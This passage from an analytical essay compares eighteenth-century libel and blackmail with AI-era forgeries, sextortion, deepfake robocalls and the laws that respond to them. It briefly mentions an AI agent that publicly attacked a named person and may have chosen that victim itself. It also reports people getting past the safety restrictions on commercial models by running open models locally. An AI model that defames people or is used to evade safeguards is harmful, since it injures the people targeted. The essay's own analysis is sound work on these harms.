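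Suppose a pupil wants to humiliate a classmate by sending a fake picture to 30 others in a group chat, which costs nothing. As before, the numbers are invented. Each viewer is worth 2 to the attacker, and b can be set at 1 because the picture humiliates the classmate even if viewers know it is fake. The gain is therefore 60. If a convincing forgery costs 1,000 because it takes a photographer and a darkroom, the attacker loses 940 even with no risk of punishment. If an app can make it for 1, the attacker nets 59, less the expected penalty.

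So the sum becomes positive, provided the penalty stays below 59. How likely that is depends on laws about removing such images and on whether anyone can trace the sender. AI changes the calculation for forged pictures and for researched attacks by strangers, but not for a cruel rhyme about the same classmate, which would have been worth writing in 1607.

Some attackers, though, have never cared about profit. Whoever wrote the Melbury poem composed 149 lines with no prospect of selling a copy. If spite is enough motive, cheaper tools might add few attacks, because spiteful people would have attacked anyway.

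But v can stand for satisfaction as well as money, and spite varies in strength. Only someone with an intense hatred will bother with a forgery that takes a darkroom and an accomplice. People who are bored or mildly annoyed are far more numerous, and they will make one too if it takes only a typed sentence.

The Grok episode offers some evidence for this. On 8 January X restricted image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. A determined enemy would have paid the subscription, but many users evidently did not want the images enough to pay a small fee. The evidence is imperfect because paying also ties an account to a bank card, which raises the expected penalty, and some users may have moved elsewhere. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the separate Grok app reportedly continued to produce undressed images of people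 after X tightened its rules again on 14 January. Cost also cannot explain the start of the surge. Grok was already making images before Musk posted his picture, and the main change on 31 December was that a great many people heard about it and saw its owner treating it as fun.

Gossip is a more serious problem for the claim that AI creates new victims, because it has always been able to ruin a servant or a schoolteacher at no cost to the person spreading it. In a school, a fake nude is likely to reach the same pupils a rumour would have reached, and the victim may be the same girl. In that case, AI makes the attack crueller without changing who suffers it. The forged picture still matters, because it is harder to deny than a rumour about a photograph nobody has seen.

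Gossip explains much less about attacks by strangers, because it depends on people who know the victim and tends to fade or stay local. A post on the open web can stay attached to the victim's name for years. Shambaugh worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot about his job application and be told that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. He gave no sign that this had happened, but a single employer who believed it could turn him down.

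Unlike the Dorset libeller, a stranger still has to find an audience that already cares about the victim. This is often easy online, because many people list their friends, school or employer on the same profile that supplies the photograph. A stranger who has both the picture and the list can also demand money by threatening to send those contacts the picture.

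## Blackmail and payments for silence

A blackmailer can make money from a scandal that nobody ever reads. *Blackmail, Scandal, and Revolution* (Burrows, 2006) follows sixteen French libellistes who worked in London between 1758 and 1792 and hoped that their victims or the French government would pay them to suppress their writings.

### What silence cost in London

According to *Le Diable dans un bénitier*, Morande was already living partly by blackmail before he wrote *Le Gazetier cuirassé*. The book's success persuaded him to try richer victims. He announced a sequel, *Mémoires secrets d'une femme publique*, about Madame du Barry's rise from a brothel to the king's bed. French police agents tried to kidnap him, but a London crowd set upon them. In 1774 the French government sent the playwright Beaumarchais to buy him off and, by Darnton's account, paid 32,000 livres and an annuity of 4,000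 livres. Morande then gave up libelles and helped the government against the writers who followed his example.

A later agent, Louis Valentin Goezman, posed as an Alsatian baron and paid 17,400 livres for what was supposed to be the whole edition of *Les Amours de Charlot et Toinette*, the obscene poem about Marie-Antoinette and her brother-in-law.

In 1783 the police inspector Receveur came to London to suppress three more titles, about the queen, the foreign minister and the princesse de Bouillon. He bid up to 150 louis (a louis was 24 livres) through a French bookseller. The hidden seller, Pelleport, wanted 175, which was more than Receveur had authority to spend, and the talks collapsed. Pelleport took revenge by telling the whole story in *Le Diable dans un bénitier*.

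The table converts these sums at the 1789 wage of 32 sous a day, for 300 working days a year.

| Payment | Livres | Days of a skilled worker's pay | Years of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morande's lump sum | 32,000 | 20,000 | 67 |
| Morande's annuity, each year | 4,000 | 2,500 | 8 |
| *Les Amours de Charlot et Toinette* | 17,400 | 10,875 | 36 |
| Receveur's last offer | 3,600 | 2,250 | 7½ |
| Pelleport's last demand | 4,200 | 2,625 | 9 |

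Wages in the 1770s were probably a little lower, so the older sums were worth slightly more than this. Much of the story comes from Pelleport, who had a grudge, but Manuel later confirmed it from the police archives.

Few libellistes could have earned as much from readers as these payments for silence brought in. A thousand copies of a four-sheet pamphlet sold at 10 sous each would have brought in 500 livres, or about 390 after printing. Goezman paid more than forty times that. Even Morande's best-known book, *Le Gazetier cuirassé*, earned him less than the du Barry book he suppressed. He reportedly made £800 or more from the first, roughly 19,000 livres, and received 32,000 livres for the second before the first instalment of the annuity.

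Blackmail continued after the Revolution began. The *Vie secrète de Pierre Manuel* accuses Manuel of taking 3,000 livres from the archbishop of Bordeaux in exchange for not publishing the archbishop's police file. The charge may be false, but Manuel did control the files.

### What the buyer got for the money

How much a victim should pay depends on what the payment changes. Let D be the damage that publication would do, p₁ the chance of publication if the victim refuses, and p₀ the chance of publication if the victim pays. Then the payment is worth making only if

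fee < D(p₁ − p₀)

Suppose publication would do 100,000 livres of damage and is 80 per cent likely if the victim refuses to pay. It is worth paying up to 70,000 livres if that cuts the chance of publication to 10 per cent, but only up to 10,000 if it cuts the chance to 70 per cent.

The French government had good reason to think that p₀ was high. Nobody could count the copies of a clandestine edition, and a printer could hold some back or set the type again. Darnton describes libellistes who tricked the agents into believing that nonexistent books had been printed, then took money for pretending to destroy them. Two of the titles that Receveur tried to buy were probably also invented, since they had the same subjects, the queen and the foreign minister, as the two unwritten libelles that a French dealer ordered from Neuchâtel. A blackmailer who could invent a good title had a fabrication cost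 close to zero in 1783.

Even when the government did buy the copies, the texts could still reach the public. Burrows argues that it stored suppressed libelles in the Bastille, and that publishers used them to attack the queen after 1789.

Paying one author also could not stop others from writing on the same subject. Louis XV died in May 1774, soon after Beaumarchais bought off Morande, and *Anecdotes sur Mme la comtesse du Barry*, one of the best-sellers of the illegal book trade, came out the following year. By then Madame du Barry had lost her place at court, so the government had less reason to protect her.

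The annuity was the cleverest part of the bargain with Morande because it gave him an income to lose if he came back for more. A lump sum alone would not have given him that reason to stay quiet. After eight years, the annuity would have paid him as much as the original sum. Morande stayed loyal, so the deal did what it was meant to do.

It failed because other people could see how well he had done. Pelleport arrived in London in 1783 with no money, and by then everyone in the trade knew that Versailles paid for silence. The government's agents did not help, because their jobs depended on libellistes and they had little interest in getting rid of them. After buying the poem, Goezman warned that more books on the same subject were in press, ran up a suspiciously large expense account and kept asking for money.

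Burrows finds that from about 1783 the government tended to ignore, prosecute or pursue libellistes instead of paying them. It had never followed a fixed rule. Ministers considered how serious the libelle was, whether its author seemed able to carry out the threat, and sometimes whether it mentioned them. Receveur's instructions show the policy changing, since he could still pay, but only about a ninth of Morande's lump sum. The three titles in question included one on the queen's sex life, which was hardly less embarrassing than Madame du Barry's past, so the lower price probably reflects less confidence that payment would buy silence.

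Refusing to pay did the French government some harm each time a book was then published, as *Le Diable dans un bénitier* was. But the government was the main buyer of silence and expected to face more libellistes, so it could hope that refusing would deter enough future threats to make up for the harm. The police also lured Pelleport to Boulogne and put him in the Bastille in 1784.

### Paid paragraphs and the Cruikshank pledge

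London newspapers sold silence too, usually for much smaller sums. An editor could charge for printing a paragraph about somebody, for leaving one out, or for contradicting one already in print, so the same rumour could earn money more than once. Darnton notes that two clergymen, Henry Bate ("the Reverend Bruiser") and William Jackson ("Doctor Viper"), were notorious for this kind of scandal in the 1770s.

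Newspaper blackmail worked differently from Morande's. A newspaper had columns to fill every day, so a threatening paragraph cost almost nothing to produce, and the editor didn't need a victim as prominent as a king's mistress. He could threaten anyone with a little money and a name readers would recognise. An editor who expected to stay in business also had some reason to keep quiet once paid.

George IV bought silence from caricaturists around the time he came to the throne in 1820. Mellors and Kirk's *Royal bribed cartoonist not to depict him in “immoral situation”*, an auction house's article, reports that George Cruikshank, the leading caricaturist of the day, accepted £100 and that the receipt survives in the Royal Library at Windsor. The sum was about 400 days' pay for a London craftsman earning five shillings a day. The publisher Lewis Marks reportedly received £500 and then praised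 the king ludicrously, but this payment is less well supported because the article cites no document for it. The article also claims that Cruikshank never meant to keep his pledge, which the receipt can't prove.

The pledge covered only "immoral" situations, which left Cruikshank free to mock the king's politics. Between 1819 and 1821 he and the radical publisher William Hone produced at least sixteen pamphlets, some of which sold more than 100,000 copies. At a shilling each, the price of a broadside the two men published in January 1819, 100,000 copies would have brought in £5,000, and a single payment of £100 could not offset income on that scale for long.

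The king also bought the engraved metal plates from which hostile prints were made. *The Most Important Design I Ever Made* (2024), a chapter of a Cruikshank biography, concludes that this did not work. The reason may be that an artist who still wanted to publish could quickly replace a plate. The chapter describes how Cruikshank sat up all night in 1819 to etch a new plate for a satirical banknote when the old one wore out.

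### Threats with generated pictures

Someone who pays a blackmailer to delete a real photograph has no proof that every copy is gone, because digital files are easy to copy. With a generated picture, even proof of deletion would not help, since the blackmailer could make another from the same public photographs in a minute. In the formula, p₀ is then almost equal to p₁, so paying gains the victim almost nothing.

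IANS's *Cyber extortionist arrested for blackmailing women using AI-morphed images* (2026) describes a case in Delhi in which a stranger sent a 19-year-old woman an altered image of herself on WhatsApp and demanded Rs 30,000 to delete it. Her family paid. Some months later he demanded more, and after some bargaining she paid another Rs 10,000. He kept demanding money and also asked for the contact details of other young women. She refused, the threats continued, and she went to the police, who arrested a 30-year-old man in June 2026.

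The police allege that the man posed as a recruiter, collected women's CVs, persuaded them to join video calls to verify their identity, and used AI tools to turn screenshots of the calls into obscene images. The alleged scheme did not require the women to have any secrets. He had been arrested in two earlier cases of extortion, sexual harassment and stalking, in 2022 and 2023, so he was probably already an offender who adopted AI as a new method.

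Blackmail with real pictures takes more work than blackmail with generated ones, because the blackmailer first has to trick the victim into sending a picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this work costs 20 for each person he threatens, and that one in five pays. He breaks even at a fee of 100. If a generated picture costs 1 and only one in fifty pays, because most people know the picture is false and ignore him, he breaks even at a fee of 50. At low fees, generated pictures would be more profitable even though the share of people who pay is a tenth as large, and he could also threaten people who would never have sent a stranger a photograph. This suggests that blackmailers would charge each victim less and threaten many more people.

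Cheap fakes could eventually hurt the blackmailer too. Once everyone knows that fake nudes are common, a victim can dismiss a real one as fake, so the liar's dividend would work in the victim's favor. That would lower D and therefore the fee. It would help least in a school, where classmates may laugh at a picture even if they know it is fake.

### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 can show

Extortion with sexual images is usually called sextortion. NCJTC's *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026), a guide for American police, defines it as using explicit images, "real, stolen, or AI-generated", to make a child or teenager send more images, perform sexual acts or pay. Counts that use definitions like this do not show how many cases involved AI.

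The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) puts internet crime complaints in the United States at almost 3,000 a day. More than 75,000 complaints in 2025, or about 200 a day, concerned sextortion, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time that year. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) gives the total as 22,364, including phishing and investment schemes as well as extortion. Even if all of these had been sextortion cases, they would make up no more than 30 per cent of sextortion complaints. The true share is probably far lower, though some victims of generated images may not have mentioned AI.

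The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, takes reports about crimes against children from technology companies and the public. It received more than 36,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025 (NCMEC, 2026). *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (NCMEC, 2025) lists 13,842 for January to June 2024 and 23,593 for the same months of 2025. Subtracting these from the annual totals leaves about 22,000 for the second half of 2024 and 26,000 for the second half of 2025. Year-on-year growth therefore slowed from 70 per cent in the first half of 2025 to roughly 19 per cent in the second.

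Reports linking generative AI to child sexual exploitation rose from 6,835 to 440,419 between the same two half-years. NCMEC lists these reports separately from those of financial sextortion. Almost all of them must have concerned something else, since the sextortion count was only 23,593. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) covers a study by the research group Childlight, which found an even steeper rise and warned that limited data hide the true scale. Some of the growth in NCMEC's other categories comes from a change in the law. NCMEC explains that since 2024 platforms have had to report the online enticement of children, which overlaps with sextortion.

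British figures come closer to an answer because children who report a picture can say whether they think it is fake. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that gets child abuse images taken down, and the helpline Childline run Report Remove, where under-18s can report nude or sexual imagery of themselves. IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026) counts 1,175 reports in 2025 in which analysts confirmed illegal imagery, and 394 of these involved sextortion. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) finds that children had marked at least some of the imagery as faked in 221 of the year's confirmed reports. "Faked" covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

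The IWF does not publish the overlap between the two groups. Even if all 221 children with faked pictures had also faced extortion, 173 of the 394 sextortion cases, or 44 per cent, would have involved only pictures that the child accepted as real. The overlap is probably much smaller, because the two problems seem to affect different children. Boys made 98 per cent of the sextortion reports in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that, among the AI-generated abuse images the IWF found in the first half of 2026, girls appeared in 98 per cent of those with a recorded age and gender. The comparison is imperfect because a blackmailer's fake may never leave a private chat, so the IWF's analysts may never see it.

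Descriptions of how the crime works also suggest that offenders use real pictures. IWF's *Sexually Coerced Extortion* mentions children whom offenders drew into intimate online encounters and recorded without their knowledge. Offenders often write the threat across the picture, along with personal details and accusations of serious crimes, which may be false even when the photograph is real. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* (2025) says that offenders typically trick victims, often teenage boys, into sharing the images.

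British children reported suspected fakes 420 times in the first six months of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026) found that sextortion reports had also passed the previous year's total. Both kinds of report came in at roughly double the 2025 rate, so the figures do not show that fakes drove the increase in extortion. Greater awareness of the reporting service may explain part of the rise.

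The evidence supports the prediction of many more victims, but AI does not seem to be the main cause so far. Cheap messaging had already made mass blackmail possible by the time NCMEC began tracking it in 2022. There is less evidence on prices. The IWF describes demands for money or gift cards, and the Rs 30,000 in Delhi was less than two months' pay on the local minimum wage for unskilled work. Pelleport's failed demand came to nearly nine years' pay for a skilled worker. One case cannot establish a typical price, but a sum that a teenager could pay is bound to be much smaller than one that a foreign ministry could pay.

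Paying blackmailers does not seem to work any better now than it did for Versailles. Digi.no's *16 saker om seksuell utpressing på tre uker i Nordland* quotes Norwegian police investigator Fiona Strand as saying that blackmailers keep asking for more money after being paid and often share the pictures anyway. Norway's national crime police found at least 1,891 victims of financial sextortion between January 2023 and October 2024. Only about 5 per cent of several hundred victims identified by other means had reported the crime.

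The French government dealt with many libellistes and eventually stopped paying them, but a 15-year-old usually meets a blackmailer only once and tells nobody. Each new victim is therefore as likely to pay as the last, so blackmailers have no reason to stop, even though victims get nothing for their money.

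## Punishment, liability and anonymity

Expecting punishment may deter an author from publishing a scandal that would otherwise be profitable. Eighteenth-century governments could do little to catch more libellers, so they treated the few they caught harshly.

### What a libeller risked

Pelleport was one of the few. After *Le Diable dans un bénitier* came out, Morande, who by then worked for the French government, got hold of page proofs with corrections in Pelleport's handwriting and sent them to the Paris police. They had Pelleport in the Bastille by 11 July 1784. A French minister could imprison a writer without trial by a *lettre de cachet*, an order bearing the king's signature that usually set no date for release. Pelleport spent more than four years there. Darnton writes that Pelleport got out only because Vergennes, the foreign minister he had offended, had died and the new ministers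 had more pressing business.

English writers could go to prison for seditious libel, the crime of publishing anything that brought the government into contempt, and truth was no defence. Until 1792 the jury decided only whether the defendant had published the words and whom they referred to, and the judge decided whether they were criminal. In 1763 John Wilkes, a member of Parliament, attacked a royal speech in an issue of his paper *The North Briton*. He fled to Paris before his trial, much as French libellistes fled to London. He came back in 1768, and the court sentenced him to 22 months in prison and fined him £1,000 for that issue and an obscene poem.

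The American Sedition Act of 1798 had milder terms. It punished false, scandalous and malicious writing against the federal government with up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $2,000, but defendants could plead truth. That defense was little help to James Callender, because much of his pamphlet against President Adams was opinion, which cannot be proved true. He served nine months and wrote a second volume in jail. Jefferson pardoned him in 1801.

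### Hiding the author

A legal French book carried its censor's approval and its publisher's address. The title page of *Le Gazetier cuirassé* placed its printer "a hundred leagues from the Bastille, at the sign of liberty". *Le Diable dans un bénitier* carried a fake approval and the address of the royal printing shop. It credited an author whom Darnton has not been able to identify and falsely named a real royal censor as its editor. It was dedicated to the navy minister, whom it slandered. These false imprints can't have fooled many people, but a policeman could not learn from either book who had made it.

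Cutting victims' names short, as Morande did with "the Chancel…" and "the duc d'Aiguil…", gave authors little legal protection and probably did more to amuse readers. English prosecutors stated in the indictment whom they thought each blank referred to and asked the jury to agree, while French ministers could act without a jury.

The libellistes were safer in London, where the French police could reach them only by kidnapping. Pelleport, not a neutral witness, claimed that inspector Receveur brought a carriage with a hidden compartment big enough for a bound prisoner. The libellistes heard of the plan and published a broadside calling on Britons to resist it. An earlier agent, Alexis d'Anouilh, went to London disguised as an umbrella merchant and returned with a scheme to bribe Parliament to outlaw libels against foreigners such as the queen of France. According to Pelleport, the navy minister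 listened to the scheme and then sent him to the Bastille. English courts could already punish such libels without a new law, and in 1788 one sent the agitator Lord George Gordon to prison partly for libelling Marie-Antoinette.

Printers and booksellers were easier to find than authors, because they had premises, heavy equipment and customers. After Wilkes's attack on the royal speech, ministers issued a warrant that named nobody, and officials arrested 49 people while looking for the authors, printers and publishers. In 1769 a writer who called himself Junius published an open letter to George III in a London newspaper. Nobody has proved who Junius was. The government prosecuted the newspaper's printer and several booksellers. The printer escaped punishment when his jury returned an ambiguous verdict, but a jury convicted one of the booksellers, John Almon, for selling a magazine that reprinted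 the letter.

Every extra person who handled a libel could testify against the author. Pelleport's own proofs exposed him, and they existed only because a printer had to send them.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The call impersonated Biden but did not accuse him of anything, so it was not a smear. The case is unusually well documented, though, and it shows that a forgery can cost far less to make than the penalty for it.

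Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, wrote the script and hired a street magician to make the recording. It cost the magician a dollar to make, according to an NBC News interview reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) records that Kramer's father paid the magician $150. A broadcasting company then placed 9,581 calls. Kramer put his total spending at about $500, or roughly five cents a call, according to Fortune (2024).

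Kramer made the calls appear to come from the household of a former chair of the state Democratic party, who was running a campaign for Biden. The FCC fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. The law forbids misleading caller identification with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the caller says, so Kramer would have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impressionist.

New Hampshire also charged him with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, which could have meant decades in prison. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges in June 2025. He admitted organising the calls but said he had meant them as a warning about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary,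 which the national party had not authorised, was a meaningless straw poll. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters who had sued. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refused to pay the voters or the FCC.

| Item | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the audio | $1 | Paid |
| Magician's fee | $150 | Paid |
| Kramer's total spending, by his own estimate | About $500 | Paid |
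| Civil judgment for three voters | $22,500 | Kramer refused to pay |
| Settlement by Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls | $1 million | Lingo agreed to pay |
| FCC fine on Kramer | $6 million | Kramer refused to pay |

The fine was 12,000 times what Kramer says he spent. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to pay it would have added $6,000 to the expected cost of the calls, so anyone who had the money to lose would worry far more about the fine than about the price of the audio. But a fine deters only as far as the government can collect it. Lingo, which had a business to protect, agreed to pay, as a printer with a shop might have. Kramer ignored both the regulator and the civil court.

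### What political creators are afraid of

People who make political content for a living seem more cautious than Kramer. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas et al., 2025) reports on 55 interviews with 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. The 35 people in Taiwan were "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The 37 in India included both defenders and "creators", such as influencers, political consultants and founders of AI startups.

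Daepp and colleagues reserve the word "deepfake" for material that attacks its subject and hides the use of AI. The defenders had expected many such deepfakes but saw few. Indian creators instead made openly artificial material, such as a video that put two opposition leaders' faces on Bollywood actors lamenting their failures. Candidates also commissioned flattering fakes of themselves, such as speeches dubbed into other languages.

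The creators said the main reasons for this were the law and their reputations. One influencer said that an arrest had made him more careful about facts. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI startup, stopped making deepfakes for a time after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal, and he later put a visible watermark on his work. Balram Vishwakarma, who had built a marketing career on a popular Instagram page, said that nobody in his small industry would hire him if they caught him doing something shady.

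Technical limits held back amateurs but not professionals. Technologists avoided the safety restrictions on commercial models by running open models on their own machines, and campaigns could buy an audience by hiring influencers or paying content farms, which build up accounts to sell their reach. Daepp and colleagues therefore disagree with Simon, Altay and Mercier, who give more weight to limited distribution and to demand that is already met.

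People with no reputation to lose did not share this fear. Troll groups could abandon their accounts, and content farms could delete old posts before selling a page. Operators abroad had little reason to worry about Indian or Taiwanese courts. This would also explain why sexual deepfakes and scam adverts spread widely. Makers of sexual deepfakes often work where the law is unclear or unenforced, and scammers already risk prison, so using a deepfake adds nothing to their risk.

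Interviews are weak evidence about motives. A consultant talking to researchers from Microsoft has good reason to present himself as law-abiding, and the team interviewed no creators in Taiwan. Stronger evidence comes from Indian fact-checkers, who saw fewer voice clones from ElevenLabs, the service the magician had used for Biden's voice, after it introduced a fee of a dollar a month. The fee is trivial for a political campaign, but paying it tied each user to an account with a real name.

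### American campaigns and state deepfake laws

American campaigns have since become bolder. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying a line about the government shutdown that he had actually given to a reporter. The committee published it openly, with a small AI label. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, reports that campaigns and their allies have begun using imitations almost indistinguishable from real people.

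Fear of punishment may be fading, but American campaigns also have less to fear from the law. No federal law covers these ads. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states with laws on political deepfakes, some of which courts have blocked, and the most common type only requires a disclaimer. A campaign can comply by adding a label, but Clark and Lewandowsky found that a warning removes only part of a fake video's effect. A party committee also depends on donors who already dislike its target, so a deepfake probably harms its reputation less than it would harm that of an influencer who needs many different clients. Still, the committee behind the Schumer ad labeled it and used his real words, which suggests it had some fear of the consequences.

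Courts have struck down some of the stricter laws. California's AB 2655 would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates near elections when users reported them. A federal judge struck it down in August 2025 in a case brought by X, a satire site and others (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). In January 2026 another federal judge held Hawaii's law unconstitutional after the satirical site Babylon Bee sued. Hawaii's law came closer than California's to banning character assassination by deepfake, because it forbade people to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's "reputation or electoral prospects" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026).

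Minnesota's law is still in force. WashU Law's *Political Media* says it prohibits unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, labelled or not, if the person circulating them intends to injure the candidate or influence the election. The challengers include a YouTube commentator and Mary Franson, a state legislator. Their lawyers' page, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, calls the law an unconstitutional restriction of parody. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend it because Franson had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether such a ban is constitutional.

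### The Take It Down Act

Victims of sexual forgeries have clearer protection. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent. It covers any "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from a genuine picture. When the victim is an adult, the publisher must either intend harm or cause it, and damage to reputation counts as harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18. Threatening to publish such a picture is also a crime. When the victim is an adult, the maximum sentence for a threat is 18 months if the picture is forged and two years if it is real.

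Since 19 May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these requirements, and its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. The FTC (2026) lists 15 companies that its chairman had reminded of the deadline, including Meta, TikTok and X. The FTC also wrote to 12 "nudify" websites, which turn photographs of clothed people into sexual images. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) reports that the sites gave victims no way to request removal. Mondaq reports the first criminal conviction under the Act and the seizure of two web domains that published sexual forgeries.

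The Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January 2026 would fall outside it. It also does not help a head teacher whose enemy forges a recording of them making racist remarks. Platforms have to look only for identical copies of a reported picture. An attacker can generate a slightly different one in seconds, and the victim must then find it and send another request.

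### Defamation suits over AI output

That head teacher would have to sue for defamation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), American public officials have had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later rulings extended this rule to other public figures, while private people generally have to prove only carelessness. A forger knows that his forgery is false, so public and private victims alike could win if they can identify him.

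The best-known suits over AI output concern falsehoods that nobody intended. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim, in response to a journalist, that Walters was being sued for embezzling from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered a loss. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 Capitol riot, and Meta settled in August 2025. He sued Google over similar errors that October.

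These suits test whether a company must pay damages for false statements its model generates. They do little to change the liability of someone who uses a model to defame an enemy. A person who publishes a chatbot's claim knowing it is false is as responsible for it as one who copied it from a libelle.

### Whether there is still a printer to raid

AI may lower the expected penalty because the attacker doesn't need anyone's help. If he runs an open model on his own computer, there is no printer who could testify against him and no company with a record of what he typed. He can also leave publication to an agent, as the still-anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh claims to have done. If the agent chose its own victim, a court might struggle to find anyone who intended the attack. A lower chance of punishment matters most for obscure victims, because once fabrication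 is cheap, only the penalty still protects them.

Using a local model hides who made a forgery but does not hide who distributed it, and the robocall case illustrates why. If Kramer had cloned the voice himself, there would have been no magician to tell NBC News about it on 23 February 2024, but investigators had already found Kramer by then. They traced the calls to Lingo, which named Life Corp as the sender. In its reply to a subpoena on 7 February, Life identified the broadcaster that had used its equipment and the broadcaster's client, Kramer. All those records would have existed even if he had made the audio on a laptop at home.

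On that view, phone companies, platforms and payment firms are the new printers, because they have offices and bank accounts and a government can find them. States have started to treat the makers of AI tools the same way. Minnesota's legislature banned AI nudification in May 2026 with one vote against. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued five days before the ban took effect. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the judge's reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. The ban can make public tools harder to use, but it cannot change a model that someone has already downloaded.

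Daepp and colleagues would go further and use existing systems, such as payment accounts, to verify users of AI tools, though they warn that governments could abuse these records to suppress speech. Anonymity protects forgers, but it also protects people who publish true secrets about the powerful. A list of everyone who had paid to use a press would have helped a French minister identify both.

Almon had to answer in court for a magazine that somebody else had written and printed, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally shields American platforms from liability for what their users post. A platform must take down a forged nude within 48 hours but can usually leave up a forged confession to bribery. A foreign website may ignore the takedown rule, as the London printers ignored French rules.

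How much effort goes into tracing an attacker depends on the victim. The FCC worked on the Biden calls with New Hampshire's attorney general, the Justice Department, a task force of 51 attorneys general and the telephone industry's own tracing group. A teacher whose employer receives an anonymous email with a forged recording would normally have to sue an unnamed defendant, persuade a judge to order the email provider to release its records, and pay a lawyer throughout. Even then, the records may not identify the sender if he used a throwaway account and a service that hides his location.

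## Speed, timing and rebuttal

Tracing an anonymous sender through the courts can take months, but a voter or an employer may act on the accusation within days. The victim can respond faster by denying it. Whether the denial works depends on how long it takes the attacker to make the story, the story to spread, and the victim to produce a denial that people believe.

Generative AI has cut the time needed to make a fake to minutes, but it is less clear that this makes fakes more damaging. A denial helps only once people believe it. Parnell denounced the Pigott letter on the day it appeared, but he needed 22 months to prove it was forged.

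### The gap between spread and denial

Suppose a false story gains g believers a day until a convincing denial appears, R days after publication. From then on it gains nobody, and h believers a day change their minds. If the attacker cares about what people think on a particular date, T days after publication, the number of believers on that date is:

gT, if T is no longer than R

gR − h(T − R), if T is longer than R (and never less than zero)

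In this invented example, 5,000 people a day change their minds after the denial.

| Days from publication to the vote (T) | Days to a convincing denial (R) | Believers at the vote if the story gains 10,000 a day | Believers at the vote if it gains 20,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 15,000 | 65,000 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 5,000 |

Faster spread helps the attacker a great deal when a denial takes five days but hardly at all when it takes one. The best time to publish is R days before the vote, where R is the number of days a denial takes. Publishing earlier gives the victim time to win people back, and publishing later gives the story less time to spread. A story published at the best time has gR believers on the day of the vote, where g is the speed of spread, so a technology that doubled that speed and halved the time to a denial would leave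 the attacker no better off.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to make the forgery. Election dates are public at least some weeks ahead, so a forger can finish early and wait.

The model understates the harm to victims. Stories usually get most of their readers soon after publication, so a denial on the third day may be hardly better than one on the fifth. The experiments with deepfake warnings also found that some people go on believing a story after accepting that it is fake, so the zeros in the table are too low.

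### Roorback, Morey and Zinoviev

In the late summer of 1844 the Ithaca Chronicle, a pro-Whig newspaper in New York State, printed a supposed extract from the travels of a Baron Roorback. It described a gang of slaves being taken to be sold, forty of whom were branded with the initials of James K. Polk, the Democratic candidate for president. The forger had invented Roorback, copied the passage from a real travel book by the English geologist George Featherstonhaugh, and added the sentence about Polk. Polk did own slaves, which made the story easier to believe.

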